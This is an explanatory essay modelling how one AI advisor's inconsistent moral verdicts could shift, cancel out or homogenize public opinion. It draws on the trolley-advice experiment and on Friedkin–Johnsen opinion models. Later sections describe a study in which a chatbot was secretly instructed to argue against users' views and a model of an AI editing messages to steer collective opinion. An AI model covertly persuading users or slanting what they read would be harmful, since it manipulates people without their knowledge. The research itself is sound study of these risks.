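# What happens to public moral opinion when one AI advisor gives millions of people inconsistent verdicts

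## The question, the experiment that raised it and a simple model of opinion change

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for moral advice as well as for facts and computer code. They might ask whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, or what an adult child owes to a parent who was never there. Friends, clergy and newspaper columnists have long answered such questions, but a single AI assistant answers millions of people. It may tell some of them that an act is right and others that the same act is wrong, and because each conversation is private, none of them sees what the others were told.

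The effect of an AI assistant's inconsistent verdicts on public moral opinion is an open question. The assistant may pull everyone towards similar views, split people into opposed groups, or shift individuals at random while leaving public opinion as a whole unchanged. Another view is that varied answers protect a worthwhile kind of moral disagreement. The evidence comes partly from experiments on how far one piece of advice shifts one person's opinion, and partly from opinion dynamics, a branch of mathematical sociology that models how opinions change when many people influence one another.

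We call the widely used assistant the *advisor*, and its answer to one person on one moral question a *verdict*. A verdict of "right" scores 1 and a verdict of "wrong" scores 0.

### The trolley experiment

The question goes back to a short experiment from the first weeks of ChatGPT. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked the chatbot on December 14, 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They asked in a new conversation each time, varying the wording but not the substance. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. (ChatGPT later stopped picking a side on this dilemma.) The researchers kept three answers of each kind.

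A week later they showed these answers to 1,851 US residents, who were recruited online and paid $1.25 each for about five minutes. Each participant read a screenshot of one answer and then judged one version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, which they described as an AI-powered chatbot, and told the rest that it came from "a moral advisor". The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each answer.

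At the end, participants had to pick from a list who had advised them and what the advice had been. Only 767 (41%) got both right, and the analysis covers just this group, as the researchers had announced in advance.

In the bridge dilemma, when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, 63% of the people who read advice for the sacrifice said that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. The 767 people were split among eight combinations of dilemma, direction and source, so each percentage is based on about a hundred people, and the 38-point gap has a margin of error of very roughly 13 points either way. Advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made little difference. In the bridge dilemma, advice attributed to a "moral advisor" had a somewhat larger effect than advice attributed to ChatGPT,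 but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Later studies have supported the basic finding. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two further studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. Some decisions, especially those rooted in negative emotions, hardly changed. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl again found that ChatGPT's advice had an influence in a 2025 follow-up.

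Participants did not seem to notice that the advice had influenced them. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. That 80% could all be right, because a 38-point gap can arise when only 19 in every hundred people change their minds, if the two groups move in opposite directions. Better evidence comes from the judgments that participants claimed they would have reached unaided, which Krügel and colleagues worked out. If people could discount the advice's influence, these judgments would be the same whichever answer they had read. Instead, the gap persisted in all four comparisons, and in three of them it had not measurably shrunk. Participants were more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others, as only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without it. In addition, 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

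Outside the laboratory, a person who mistakes an advisor's verdict for their own conviction will defend it to friends and report it to pollsters, so asking people whether an advisor has influenced them will not reveal much of its influence.

### From one reader to a population

The study measured only how each participant reacted to one answer, read alone. We can extend its results to a population by supposing that everybody faces the bridge dilemma, reads one answer from ChatGPT and reacts as the participants did. Public approval of the push would then be 63% if every answer argued for it and 25% if every answer argued against it. If a fair coin decided separately for each person which answer they read, approval would be 44%, the midpoint. Among a million people, chance in the coin tosses would rarely shift that figure by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

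If one coin toss decides the advice for everybody, approval comes out at either 63% or 25%, and 44% is only the average of those two possible results. Each person faces the same even odds as when everyone gets a separate toss, but the odds for overall approval are very different. An advisor that says "for" to everyone until a software update and "against" to everyone afterwards is closer to the single-toss case.

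The 44% approval rate under coin-flip advice does not show whether such advice changes opinion overall, because every condition in the experiment included advice. Nobody knows how many of these participants would have approved of the push with no advice at all. If 44% would have approved, the two kinds of advice cancel exactly. If 25% would have, the advice against the push changed nothing on balance, and the advice for it accounts for the random advisor raising approval by 19 points. If 63% would have, the random advisor lowered approval by 19 points. Most people in earlier surveys disapprove of pushing the stranger, so a baseline of 63% is unlikely, but a wide range of others remains possible.

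The researchers also kept only participants who could say afterwards what the advice had been, and these people had probably read it more carefully than the 59% who were dropped. Someone who skims an answer on a phone may change their opinion less than these participants did.

A coin flip may also be the wrong model of how ChatGPT came to contradict itself. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports that the bot "would randomly argue for or against the sacrifice" as the researchers rephrased the question. Because the wording changed from prompt to prompt, the design does not separate chance from sensitivity to wording. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, attributed the contradictions to wording in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), and concluded that the advice was "essentially random"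 for practical purposes. That conclusion holds only if the wording is unrelated to what the asker already thinks. A person who types "Surely it's monstrous to push a man to his death?" has revealed which way they lean. If the answer follows that lean, verdicts will vary with people's existing opinions instead of randomly.

Many people could receive such verdicts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they used AI chatbots, 24% used them daily, and 10% turned to them for emotional support or advice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found more personal use under a broader definition that includes entertainment and role-play. It reports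 that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of that group, 53%, or about one in seven adult internet users, turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people.

Figures on moral advice specifically are harder to find. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classed about 6% of a sample of one million conversations as requests for personal guidance. Ethics was one of nine categories. Health, careers, relationships and money together made up 76% of the requests, so ethics made up at most 24% of them, or less than 1.5% of all conversations. Even 1% of a billion people's conversations would include a great many moral verdicts. The figure also undercounts moral questions, because Anthropic left out requests for opinions in general terms and filed each conversation under its most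 prominent topic. A question about whether to forgive an unfaithful husband, for example, would presumably count as relationships.

### Homogenization, polarization and noise

An *opinion* here is a person's position on a moral question, expressed as a number from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), with 0.5 for someone exactly torn. We can compare the rival answers using three features of the distribution of opinions in a population: its mean; its *spread*, which is the variance, or average squared distance from the mean; and its shape, especially whether it has one hump or two.

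*Homogenization* means that opinions become less spread out. *Polarization* means that opinions move into two separate groups, especially ones that match existing camps such as political parties or religions. *Noise* means that individual opinions shift in no common direction.

| Outcome | Mean | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | May move or stay | Falls | One narrower hump, if there was one before |
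| Polarization | May move or stay | Usually rises | Two humps, above all one for each camp |
| Noise that cancels out | Stays | May rise | Roughly the old shape, somewhat blurred |

The mean cannot separate these cases, since it can stay at 0.5 in all of them. The variance is more informative but still not enough. If half the population sits at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04. A population spread evenly between about 0.15 and 0.85 has the same mean and variance but contains no camps. We therefore also need to look at the shape of the distribution and at which people hold which views. If a coin flip sends half of all conservatives and half of all liberals to each side of a question, two humps may appear, but party membership would not predict a person's view. If the advisor instead mirrored each political camp's existing leanings back at it, the two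 humps would follow party lines, which is what people usually fear when they talk about polarization.

The claim that the effects of random verdicts "cancel out" is about the mean opinion. Individuals moved by a random verdict still hold changed opinions, and some may act on them.

The trolley experiment recorded only yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell from them how the change in opinion was distributed across people. A 38-point gap in approval could come from a minority who changed their minds completely, or from a large number of people near the middle who shifted slightly, but enough to change their answer.

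### Averaging models

The simplest mathematical account of how opinions change in a group is repeated averaging. The social psychologist John French proposed an early form of it and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized it; most authors now speak of the DeGroot model. At each step every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included. In symbols, if x_i(t) is the opinion of person i at step t,

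x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t),

where w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives an example with three people in a row. The person in the middle hears both neighbours, and the two at the ends hear only the middle person. At each step, everyone takes the average of their own opinion and those they hear. If the starting opinions are 1, 0 and 0, they become 0.50, 0.33 and 0 after one step, and about 0.42, 0.28 and 0.17 after two. All three eventually converge to 2/7, or about 0.29. The middle person's starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final opinion, compared with 2/7 for each of the others, because more people listen to the middle person.

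The model normally ends in full agreement. This happens whenever everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and at least one person's opinion can reach all the others, directly or through a chain of listeners. Real societies do not behave like this, and the psychologist Robert Abelson was early to see the problem. Since such a wide class of models ended in universal agreement, he wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", meaning the clustering of opinions around two positions that studies of divided communities kept finding.

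One partial solution is to make people stubborn. In the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, people average their neighbours' opinions over and over but stay partly attached to their *starting opinion*, written s_i:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) · s_i.

The number λ_i, between 0 and 1, measures how open person i is to influence. If λ_i is 1 for everyone, the model reduces to DeGroot's, and a person with λ_i = 0 never changes their opinion. Some papers, including *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), write the equation with stubbornness, 1 − λ_i, instead of openness. If the same three people in a row each have λ_i = 1/2, their opinions now settle at about 0.72, 0.15 and 0.05, which are closer together than at the start but still different.

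Unlike many rivals, this model has some experimental support. Proskurnikov and Tempo point to experiments that validated it in small and medium-sized groups, though these were far smaller than a country. In the model, every final opinion is a weighted average of starting opinions, so nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. The model can therefore explain why a division survives, but not how it widens, unless something outside the group influences its members.

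The sociologist Michael Taylor had already added such an outside push to Abelson's model. His "communication sources", such as mass media, hold fixed positions and draw people towards them, and he showed that they typically keep a group from reaching agreement. An AI advisor resembles a communication source in that it influences people without being influenced by them. But unlike a newspaper, which prints the same editorial for all its readers, the advisor can give each person a different verdict.

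### The working model

Adding a verdict to the Friedkin–Johnsen equation gives a model in which the rival views can be stated side by side:

**new opinion = (1 − α − β) · starting opinion + β · average of peers + α · verdict**

or, for person i,

x_i(t+1) = (1 − α − β) · s_i + β · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) + α · v_i.

Here v_i is the verdict that person i received, 1 or 0. The *advisor weight* α is the share of the person's new opinion that comes from the verdict, and the *peer weight* β is the share that comes from the people around them. Both weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The remaining share, 1 − α − β, comes from the person's starting opinion. For simplicity, α and β are the same for everyone, and each person asks the advisor once and keeps the verdict in mind while talking with peers.

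Suppose a person has a starting opinion of 0.4, their peers average 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. After the verdict "right", their new opinion is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.55. After "wrong", it is 0.35. The verdict the person happens to get determines which side of the midpoint they end up on, and the two results differ by α.

This model is an illustrative extension of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, meant to make arguments precise, and its equation has not been fitted to data on AI advice. As long as β is below 1, it is the Friedkin–Johnsen model with openness β and a new anchor for each person that blends their starting opinion with the verdict they receive: [(1 − α − β) · s_i + α · v_i] / (1 − β). Opinions therefore settle, as they do in the original. Unlike in the original, they can settle further apart than they began, because verdicts are either 0 or 1 while most starting opinions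 lie in between.

Whether it does so depends on how the verdicts fall across the population, which three further numbers describe.

The *average verdict* p is the share of all askers who hear "right". An advisor with p = 0.5 favours neither side overall. With p = 0.9 it is still inconsistent, but it favours "right".

*Shared randomness* ρ is the correlation between the verdicts that different people get. At ρ = 0 each person's verdict is drawn separately, like the million coins above, and at ρ = 1 a single draw sets everyone's verdict.

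*Mirroring* κ is how strongly the verdict follows the opinion the asker already holds. In a simple picture, the advisor repeats the asker's side with probability κ and otherwise draws a verdict without regard to the asker. At κ = 0 the asker's opinion has no effect, and at κ = 1 the verdict always matches it, so p equals the share of askers who already leaned towards "right".

The trolley experiment gives a first rough estimate of the advisor weight, α. Participants had no peers to talk to, so β = 0. If we treat the approval rates as average opinions and let s be the average starting opinion, then (1 − α) · s + α = 0.63 after advice for the push and (1 − α) · s = 0.25 after advice against it. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α = 0.38, so s is about 0.40. The fair coin would then raise average approval slightly, from 40% to 44%.

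The 40%, though, is calculated from the model, not measured, and the model assumes that a verdict has the same weight whichever way it points. The 0.38 is also probably too high for everyday use of an AI advisor. It comes from attentive readers who gave their judgment minutes after reading a single answer, and a yes-or-no question can record a small shift in opinion as a complete reversal.

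## The view that random verdicts cancel out

One view is that an advisor's opposite verdicts offset each other, like separate coin tosses, and leave overall public opinion roughly unchanged.

Political scientists reached a similar conclusion about opinion polls. Survey research in the 1950s and 1960s found that most Americans knew little about politics and that their individual opinions on policy were unstable. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, nevertheless found that public opinion as a whole was steady. They collected 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, public opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal swings back and forth, only 31 showed any. They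 thought this was likely because random measurement errors and temporary changes of mind cancel out across many respondents, with different people changing their minds in opposite directions. An advisor's random verdicts would be one more source of these temporary changes.

### How far the average moves

The working model shows how nearly complete the cancellation can be. We start by averaging its equation over a whole population of N people. If everyone's opinion has the same total influence on other people, the average of what people hear from their peers is simply the average opinion, and the details of who talks to whom drop out:

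m(t+1) = (1 − α − β) · s̄ + β · m(t) + α · v̄(t).

Here m is the average opinion, s̄ is the average starting opinion, and v̄ is the share of people who hear "right". Suppose people return to the advisor every round and get a fresh verdict each time. With separate draws (ρ = 0), v̄ behaves like the share of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so its expected value is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/N.

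Each round of verdicts therefore adds α²p(1 − p)/N to the variance of the average opinion. Some variance from earlier rounds also remains, because people keep listening to peers who heard those earlier verdicts. Multiplying a random quantity by β multiplies its variance by β², so a share β² survives after one round, β⁴ after two, and so on. Together with the newest round, these shares add up to 1/(1 − β²), which gives

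variance of m = α² · p(1 − p) / [N · (1 − β²)].

With an advisor weight of 0.1, a peer weight of 0.5, an average verdict of 0.5 and a million people, the standard deviation of the average opinion (the typical size of its random movements) is about 0.006 percentage points. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 3 points, roughly five hundred times as large, so it would not detect these movements.

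If each person asks only once and remembers the verdict, as in the original version of the model, the cancellation is slightly weaker. The factor (1 − β²) in the formula becomes (1 − β)², and the standard deviation rises to 0.01 percentage points.

Unequal influence matters more. Suppose everyone gives all their peer weight to the same ten commentators, who consult the advisor like everyone else. Ten random verdicts cancel out much less reliably than a million, so the standard deviation of the average opinion rises to about 0.9 points. That is still small, but about 150 times what it would be if everyone had equal influence.

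### Random verdicts among friends

Random verdicts also cancel out within each person's social circle. They are unrelated to party, religion or friendship, so a typical group of friends will have heard a mixture.

In the example above, one verdict leaves a person 5 points higher or lower than an average verdict would have. Someone with twenty equally trusted friends responds to the average of their shifts, which is typically only about 1.1 points because some go up and others down. At a peer weight of 0.5, the person takes on half of that, or about 0.6 points. If all twenty friends had heard the same verdict, perhaps because it followed their shared politics, the person would take on 2.5 points, and the group would keep passing the shift among themselves.

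Stern and Livan (2020), in *The Impact Of Noise And Topology On Opinion Dynamics In Social Networks*, worked out this effect for whole networks. They took the Friedkin–Johnsen model and added fresh, independent noise to each person's opinion in every round, which is very close to what a random advisor does in the working model. Their formula breaks disagreement down into patterns. Each pattern has a number λ (an eigenvalue of the network) that measures how much of it survives when people average their neighbours' opinions. If two communities that rarely talk to each other hold different views, λ is close to 1, because people hear mostly the view they already share. If the differences are scattered among friends, λ is close to 0. In our symbols, the spread that random verdicts produce is

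(1/N) · Σ_i α² · p(1 − p) / (1 − β²λ_i²),

where the sum runs over all N patterns. At a peer weight of 0.5, differences between communities end up with as much as a third more variance than scattered ones. At a peer weight of 0.9 they end up with about five times as much. Stern and Livan concluded that diversity of opinion falls as communities and clusters break down. They also simulated a simpler version of the model, without stubbornness, on 900 random networks of 100 people each, and the opinions departed detectably from the predicted distribution in only 2% of cases. The simulations confirm the algebra, though whether real people pass opinions on in this way is a separate question.

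Even in the model, some noise remains after people talk, because each round brings new verdicts. Individuals remain scattered by at least 5 points around the opinions they would otherwise hold, and only the average of a large population stays almost unchanged.

### Why the average verdict does not cancel out

Averaging removes the randomness in the verdicts, but it leaves their average. In a large population with separate draws, the share of people who hear "right" is almost exactly p in every round. The average opinion stops moving when m(t+1) equals m(t). Putting p in place of v̄ and solving for m gives

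shift in the average opinion = m − s̄ = α · (p − s̄) / (1 − β).

Suppose the advisor says "right" 70% of the time and the public starts at 0.5, with the same weights as before. The verdicts alone raise the average by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 points. People then hear from peers who have also shifted, which adds another point, then half a point, and so on, until the total reaches 4 points. This is hundreds of times the random movement in the earlier example. The size of the shift does not depend on the size of the population, but it is less uncertain in a larger one.

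An advisor that splits its verdicts evenly can also move public opinion. If the public's average opinion starts at 0.8, an average verdict of 0.5 lowers it to 0.74. The average stays the same only when p equals the average starting opinion. An evenly split advisor therefore has no effect on the average when the public is already evenly divided, and otherwise pulls it towards the middle. Page and Shapiro used similar reasoning to argue that poll respondents were not just "flipping mental coins". Random answers would have produced even splits, but many of the polls showed lopsided majorities.

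Economists have had the same dispute about voters. The argument they call the Miracle of Aggregation holds that a democracy full of ignorant voters can still make good decisions if the voters' mistakes balance out. In *Majorities Against Utility*, Caplan (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that voters' errors tend to be systematic, so "they compound rather than cancel". Caplan also noted that a slight bias may do no harm when there are only two options and one is clearly better. Similarly, a 4-point shift would leave most large majorities intact and matter most where the public is nearly evenly divided.

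Page and Shapiro thought some influences could still move public opinion despite cancellation. In their data, statements by commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts in the news were associated with very large changes in collective opinion. They worried about who chose and paid those experts, and about slants across the news as a whole. If an AI advisor's average verdict were far from the public's own view, that would be a slant of this kind, however inconsistent its individual answers were.

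### When many people share a draw

The tiny fluctuations in the first calculation also depend on separate draws. If the verdicts of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the share who hear "right" is

p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the population grows, but the first does not. If the shared part of the draw is renewed in each round, the average opinion has variance

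α² · p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N] / (1 − β²).

At ρ = 1, everyone hears the same verdict in each round, and N drops out of the formula. With the same weights and a fair coin, the standard deviation is about 5.8 percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Public opinion moves between 0.4 and 0.6, although the advisor favours neither side in the long run.

Even a small correlation between users' verdicts greatly weakens the cancellation. At ρ = 0.01, two users comparing their answers would hardly notice a connection, yet the standard deviation is about 0.6 points, a hundred times what it was with separate draws. Averaging over a million people with that correlation reduces the variation only as much as averaging over about a hundred people with separate verdicts.

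The effect also depends on how long a shared draw lasts. If a software update sets the advisor's verdict for everyone and the next update is a long way off, the average opinion has time to settle at 0.6 or 0.4, 10 points from where it began.

Page and Shapiro also suggested, based on the Condorcet jury theorem, that a large public could be wiser than its members. The theorem shows that a majority of fairly reliable people is much more likely to be right than any one of them, provided they judge independently. They don't judge independently if the same random verdict has influenced them all.

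### The minimal-effects position

Even without cancellation, public opinion may change little, because mass persuasion may rarely work. The advisor weight α would then be close to zero in ordinary life, which would shrink both the shift in the average and the random fluctuations.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) take roughly this position in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a review of AI's effects on political information and persuasion. They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits. They argue that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durably changing public opinion at scale will be difficult.

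The idea goes back to studies of American election campaigns in the 1940s and 1950s, in which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and others found "minimal effects". Critics replied that rival campaigns might each be persuasive but cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman (2017) tested this reply in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters. A rival could not aim its response only at the contacted voters, so any persuasive effect should have shown up. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes had an initial effect, but it faded before election day.

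The average effect could be zero even if there were large effects in opposite directions on different people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements for such effects on 34,000 Americans in 2016. The advertisements moved ratings of candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Repetition doesn't seem to make advertisements much more effective. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, describes a campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact.

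These findings may not carry over to moral advice. Kalla and Broockman did find meaningful persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Many private moral questions, such as whether to forgive an unfaithful husband, have no party label either. Page and Shapiro also disputed the idea that news coverage has minimal effects. In their data, it accounted for most short-term changes in collective opinion.

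A more basic difference is that campaigns message people who did not ask to hear from them, whereas people go to an advisor for an answer. Even *Don't Panic Yet* acknowledges that people readily accept new information from sources they trust. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long, information-dense conversations were the most persuasive, but it was unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a study. Someone who brings a dilemma to an advisor has at least chosen to start a conversation.

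One experiment shows how much this could matter. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, some of this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

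The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Part of the reason is that the hidden version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its participants never saw a mention. But even those who did get the argument moved much less than people in the open conversation. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained discussion. The median hidden conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

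A request for a moral verdict resembles the open conversation in that the whole reply is about the question, but in the study the researchers chose the topic and told the chatbot to change people's minds. People who ask for advice may be easier to influence than these participants were, if they ask because they are undecided. Velez and colleagues expect the opposite in politics, where the people who raise the subject tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

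Small changes in attitude may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI had sizable effects on actions such as signing real petitions. These effects did not correlate with the effects on attitudes.

The minimal-effects position is better supported in its claim that people seldom ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were requests for a voting recommendation. People who never ask are affected only through their peers, so the shift in average opinion is proportional to the share who ask. If one person in ten asks about a given question, and those who ask start from the same average opinion as everyone else, the 4-point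 shift in the earlier example falls to 0.4 points.

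## The view that one advisor makes moral opinion more alike

Random verdicts may bring people's opinions closer together even if the average opinion barely changes. When people take part of their opinion from an advisor, they keep less of the starting opinions that made them differ. Those who expect homogenization therefore care more about how much opinions still vary than about the average.

### Reliance on the same models

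Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest case for this view in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are reducing the variety in how people write, which perspectives they take and how they reason.

Proponents of this view argue from how language models are trained. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which favours common patterns over rare ones. Developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful but less varied in expression. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models and pick up some of their phrasing and framing. What these people write then enters the training data of later models, which strengthens the bias towards common patterns.

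Researchers had GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, answer the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times, with a setting meant to maximize variety. Its answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and they were closest to the answers typical of rich Western democracies. The same model family contradicted itself on the trolley problem, so an advisor can evidently be inconsistent on one question and still cover a narrower range of moral views than its users do.

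People's own thinking may narrow too, at least in the short run. In experiments on creativity, participants who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more alike. In another experiment, people who wrote about social media with a model set to favour or oppose it tended to adopt that stance, both in their text and in a later survey. Sourati and colleagues consider this narrowing a loss for everyone, because groups whose members reason in different ways can outperform groups of the most able individuals.

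Most of these findings are about wording, ideas and survey answers rather than settled moral convictions. People who reason in similar ways can also reach different verdicts. For example, two heirs may both think about a will in terms of fairness but disagree about what is fair. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that some standardization helps people coordinate and that long-term studies of users' thinking are missing.

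Consulting several advisors may not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Personalization might help more. In the mathematical model of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), whether writers converge on one norm or keep their own depends partly on whether they share an assistant or each have a personalized one.

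### How a coin-tossing advisor can narrow opinion

An advisor that tosses a coin for each verdict might seem unable to make people more alike, but in the working model it can. Take one round of advice without peers (β = 0), so that each person's new opinion is (1 − α) · s + α · v. If the verdict is unrelated to the asker's starting opinion, the variances of the two parts add up, and the spread becomes

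(1 − α)² · V + α² · p(1 − p),

where V is the spread of starting opinions. The first term is smaller than V because everyone now gives less weight to the opinion they started with. The second term is the scatter that the coin tosses add. At a low advisor weight this scatter is tiny, because it grows with the square of α. The new spread is below V whenever

α < 2V / (V + p(1 − p)).

Suppose half the population starts at 0.25 and the other half at 0.75, so V is 0.0625, and the advisor tosses a fair coin. The threshold is 0.125/0.3125, or 0.4. With an advisor weight of 0.1, someone who starts at 0.25 moves up to 0.325 after "right" and down to 0.225 after "wrong". Half the population therefore becomes more extreme, but the steps towards the middle are three times as long as the steps away from it, because a verdict moves people more when they start further from it.

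| Advisor weight (α) | Spread after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | −15% |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | −20% |
| 0.38 | 0.060 | −4% |
| 0.4 | 0.0625 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | +25% |

The trolley experiment puts the advisor weight at roughly 0.38, just inside the threshold. The weight is probably lower in everyday use, so the narrowing could be larger than at 0.38, though it disappears as the weight approaches zero.

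The result depends on how divided people are initially. If starting opinions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, V is 0.01 and the threshold falls to about 0.08. A coin-tossing advisor therefore tends to reduce disagreement on divisive questions and create it on questions where people largely agreed. An advisor that favours one side adds less scatter, so with p = 0.9 and the original two groups, the threshold rises to about 0.82.

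Opinion narrows more if everyone hears the same verdict. The scatter disappears and the spread falls to (1 − α)² · V at any advisor weight, although the average may swing widely from one draw to the next. Milder answers also strengthen the narrowing. The model's verdicts are all 0 or 1, but a real advisor often gives an answer in between. If its answers vary less than people's starting opinions, as the surveys of GPT-3.5 found, the threshold is above 1, and the advisor narrows opinion however much weight people give it.

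Talking to peers lowers the threshold. Conversation narrows opinion even without an advisor, so the scatter from random verdicts matters more by comparison. If everyone gives the population's average opinion a weight of 0.5, the threshold in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

The working model also assumes that people stay permanently attached to their starting opinions. If each consultation instead starts from the opinion the last one produced, the narrowing accumulates. With an advisor weight of 0.1 and a fresh coin toss each time, only 12% of the original variance is left after ten consultations. The total spread eventually settles at about 0.013, roughly a fifth of its starting value, with opinions scattered randomly around 0.5. People would be more alike, and their remaining differences would come from the coin tosses rather than from their upbringing, faith or experience.

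### An AI that edits what people say to each other

An AI system can also influence opinion by rewriting the messages that people send one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, added such an editor to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Their λ stands for stubbornness, not for openness as in the earlier version of the equation. If everyone is equally stubborn, the update rule is

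x_i(t+1) = λ · s_i + (1 − λ) · Σ_j w_ij · y_j(t),

where y_j is the opinion that others see in person j's message after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version, editing moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point:

y_j = m · x_j + (1 − m) · ν.

The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that editing leaves unchanged. The strength of the editing is 1 − m. With ν = 0.8 and m = 0.9, for example, a post that expresses an opinion of 0.3 reads as 0.35 after editing, while a post at 0.8 stays where it is. Putting this into the update rule gives

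x_i(t+1) = λ · s_i + (1 − λ) · m · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) + (1 − λ)(1 − m) · ν.

The last term is the same for everyone and never changes, so the AI affects people as if each of them had one more acquaintance who always held the opinion ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore call it an "invisible neighbor."

Editing everybody's starting opinion once would change the average by (1 − m)(ν − s̄), which they call the one-off bias. But people respond to edited messages, write new messages that reflect their changed opinions, and the AI edits those as well. If everyone's opinion has the same total influence on others, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

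(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.1, m = 0.9, ν = 0.8 and an average starting opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The multiplier is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7, so the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.14, from 0.50 to 0.64. It rises by 0.027 in the first round, 0.022 in the second, 0.018 in the third and less each round after that.

The multiplier is above 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so amplification depends heavily on how stubborn people are. At λ = 0.5, the multiplier in this example is 0.91, so the final shift is slightly smaller than the one-off bias. If nobody were stubborn, everyone would end up at 0.8.

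In the same equation, editing can reduce disagreement. Suppose the population consists of two equal camps, at 0.3 and 0.7, whose members give 97.5% of their peer weight to their own camp. Without editing, the camps settle at about 0.36 and 0.64, a gap of 0.28. With editing, they settle at about 0.56 and 0.73, a gap of 0.17. Both camps end up closer to the AI's neutral point, and the gap shrinks because some of the weight that people gave to their own camp now goes to the same outside opinion.

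In the model, editing a message changes what other people read but not the author's opinion, so it has no effect on anyone who ignores their peers. A verdict directly affects the person who asks for it, even if they never discuss the question with anyone. It can also contradict that person outright, whereas an edit usually makes only a small change to what the author wrote.

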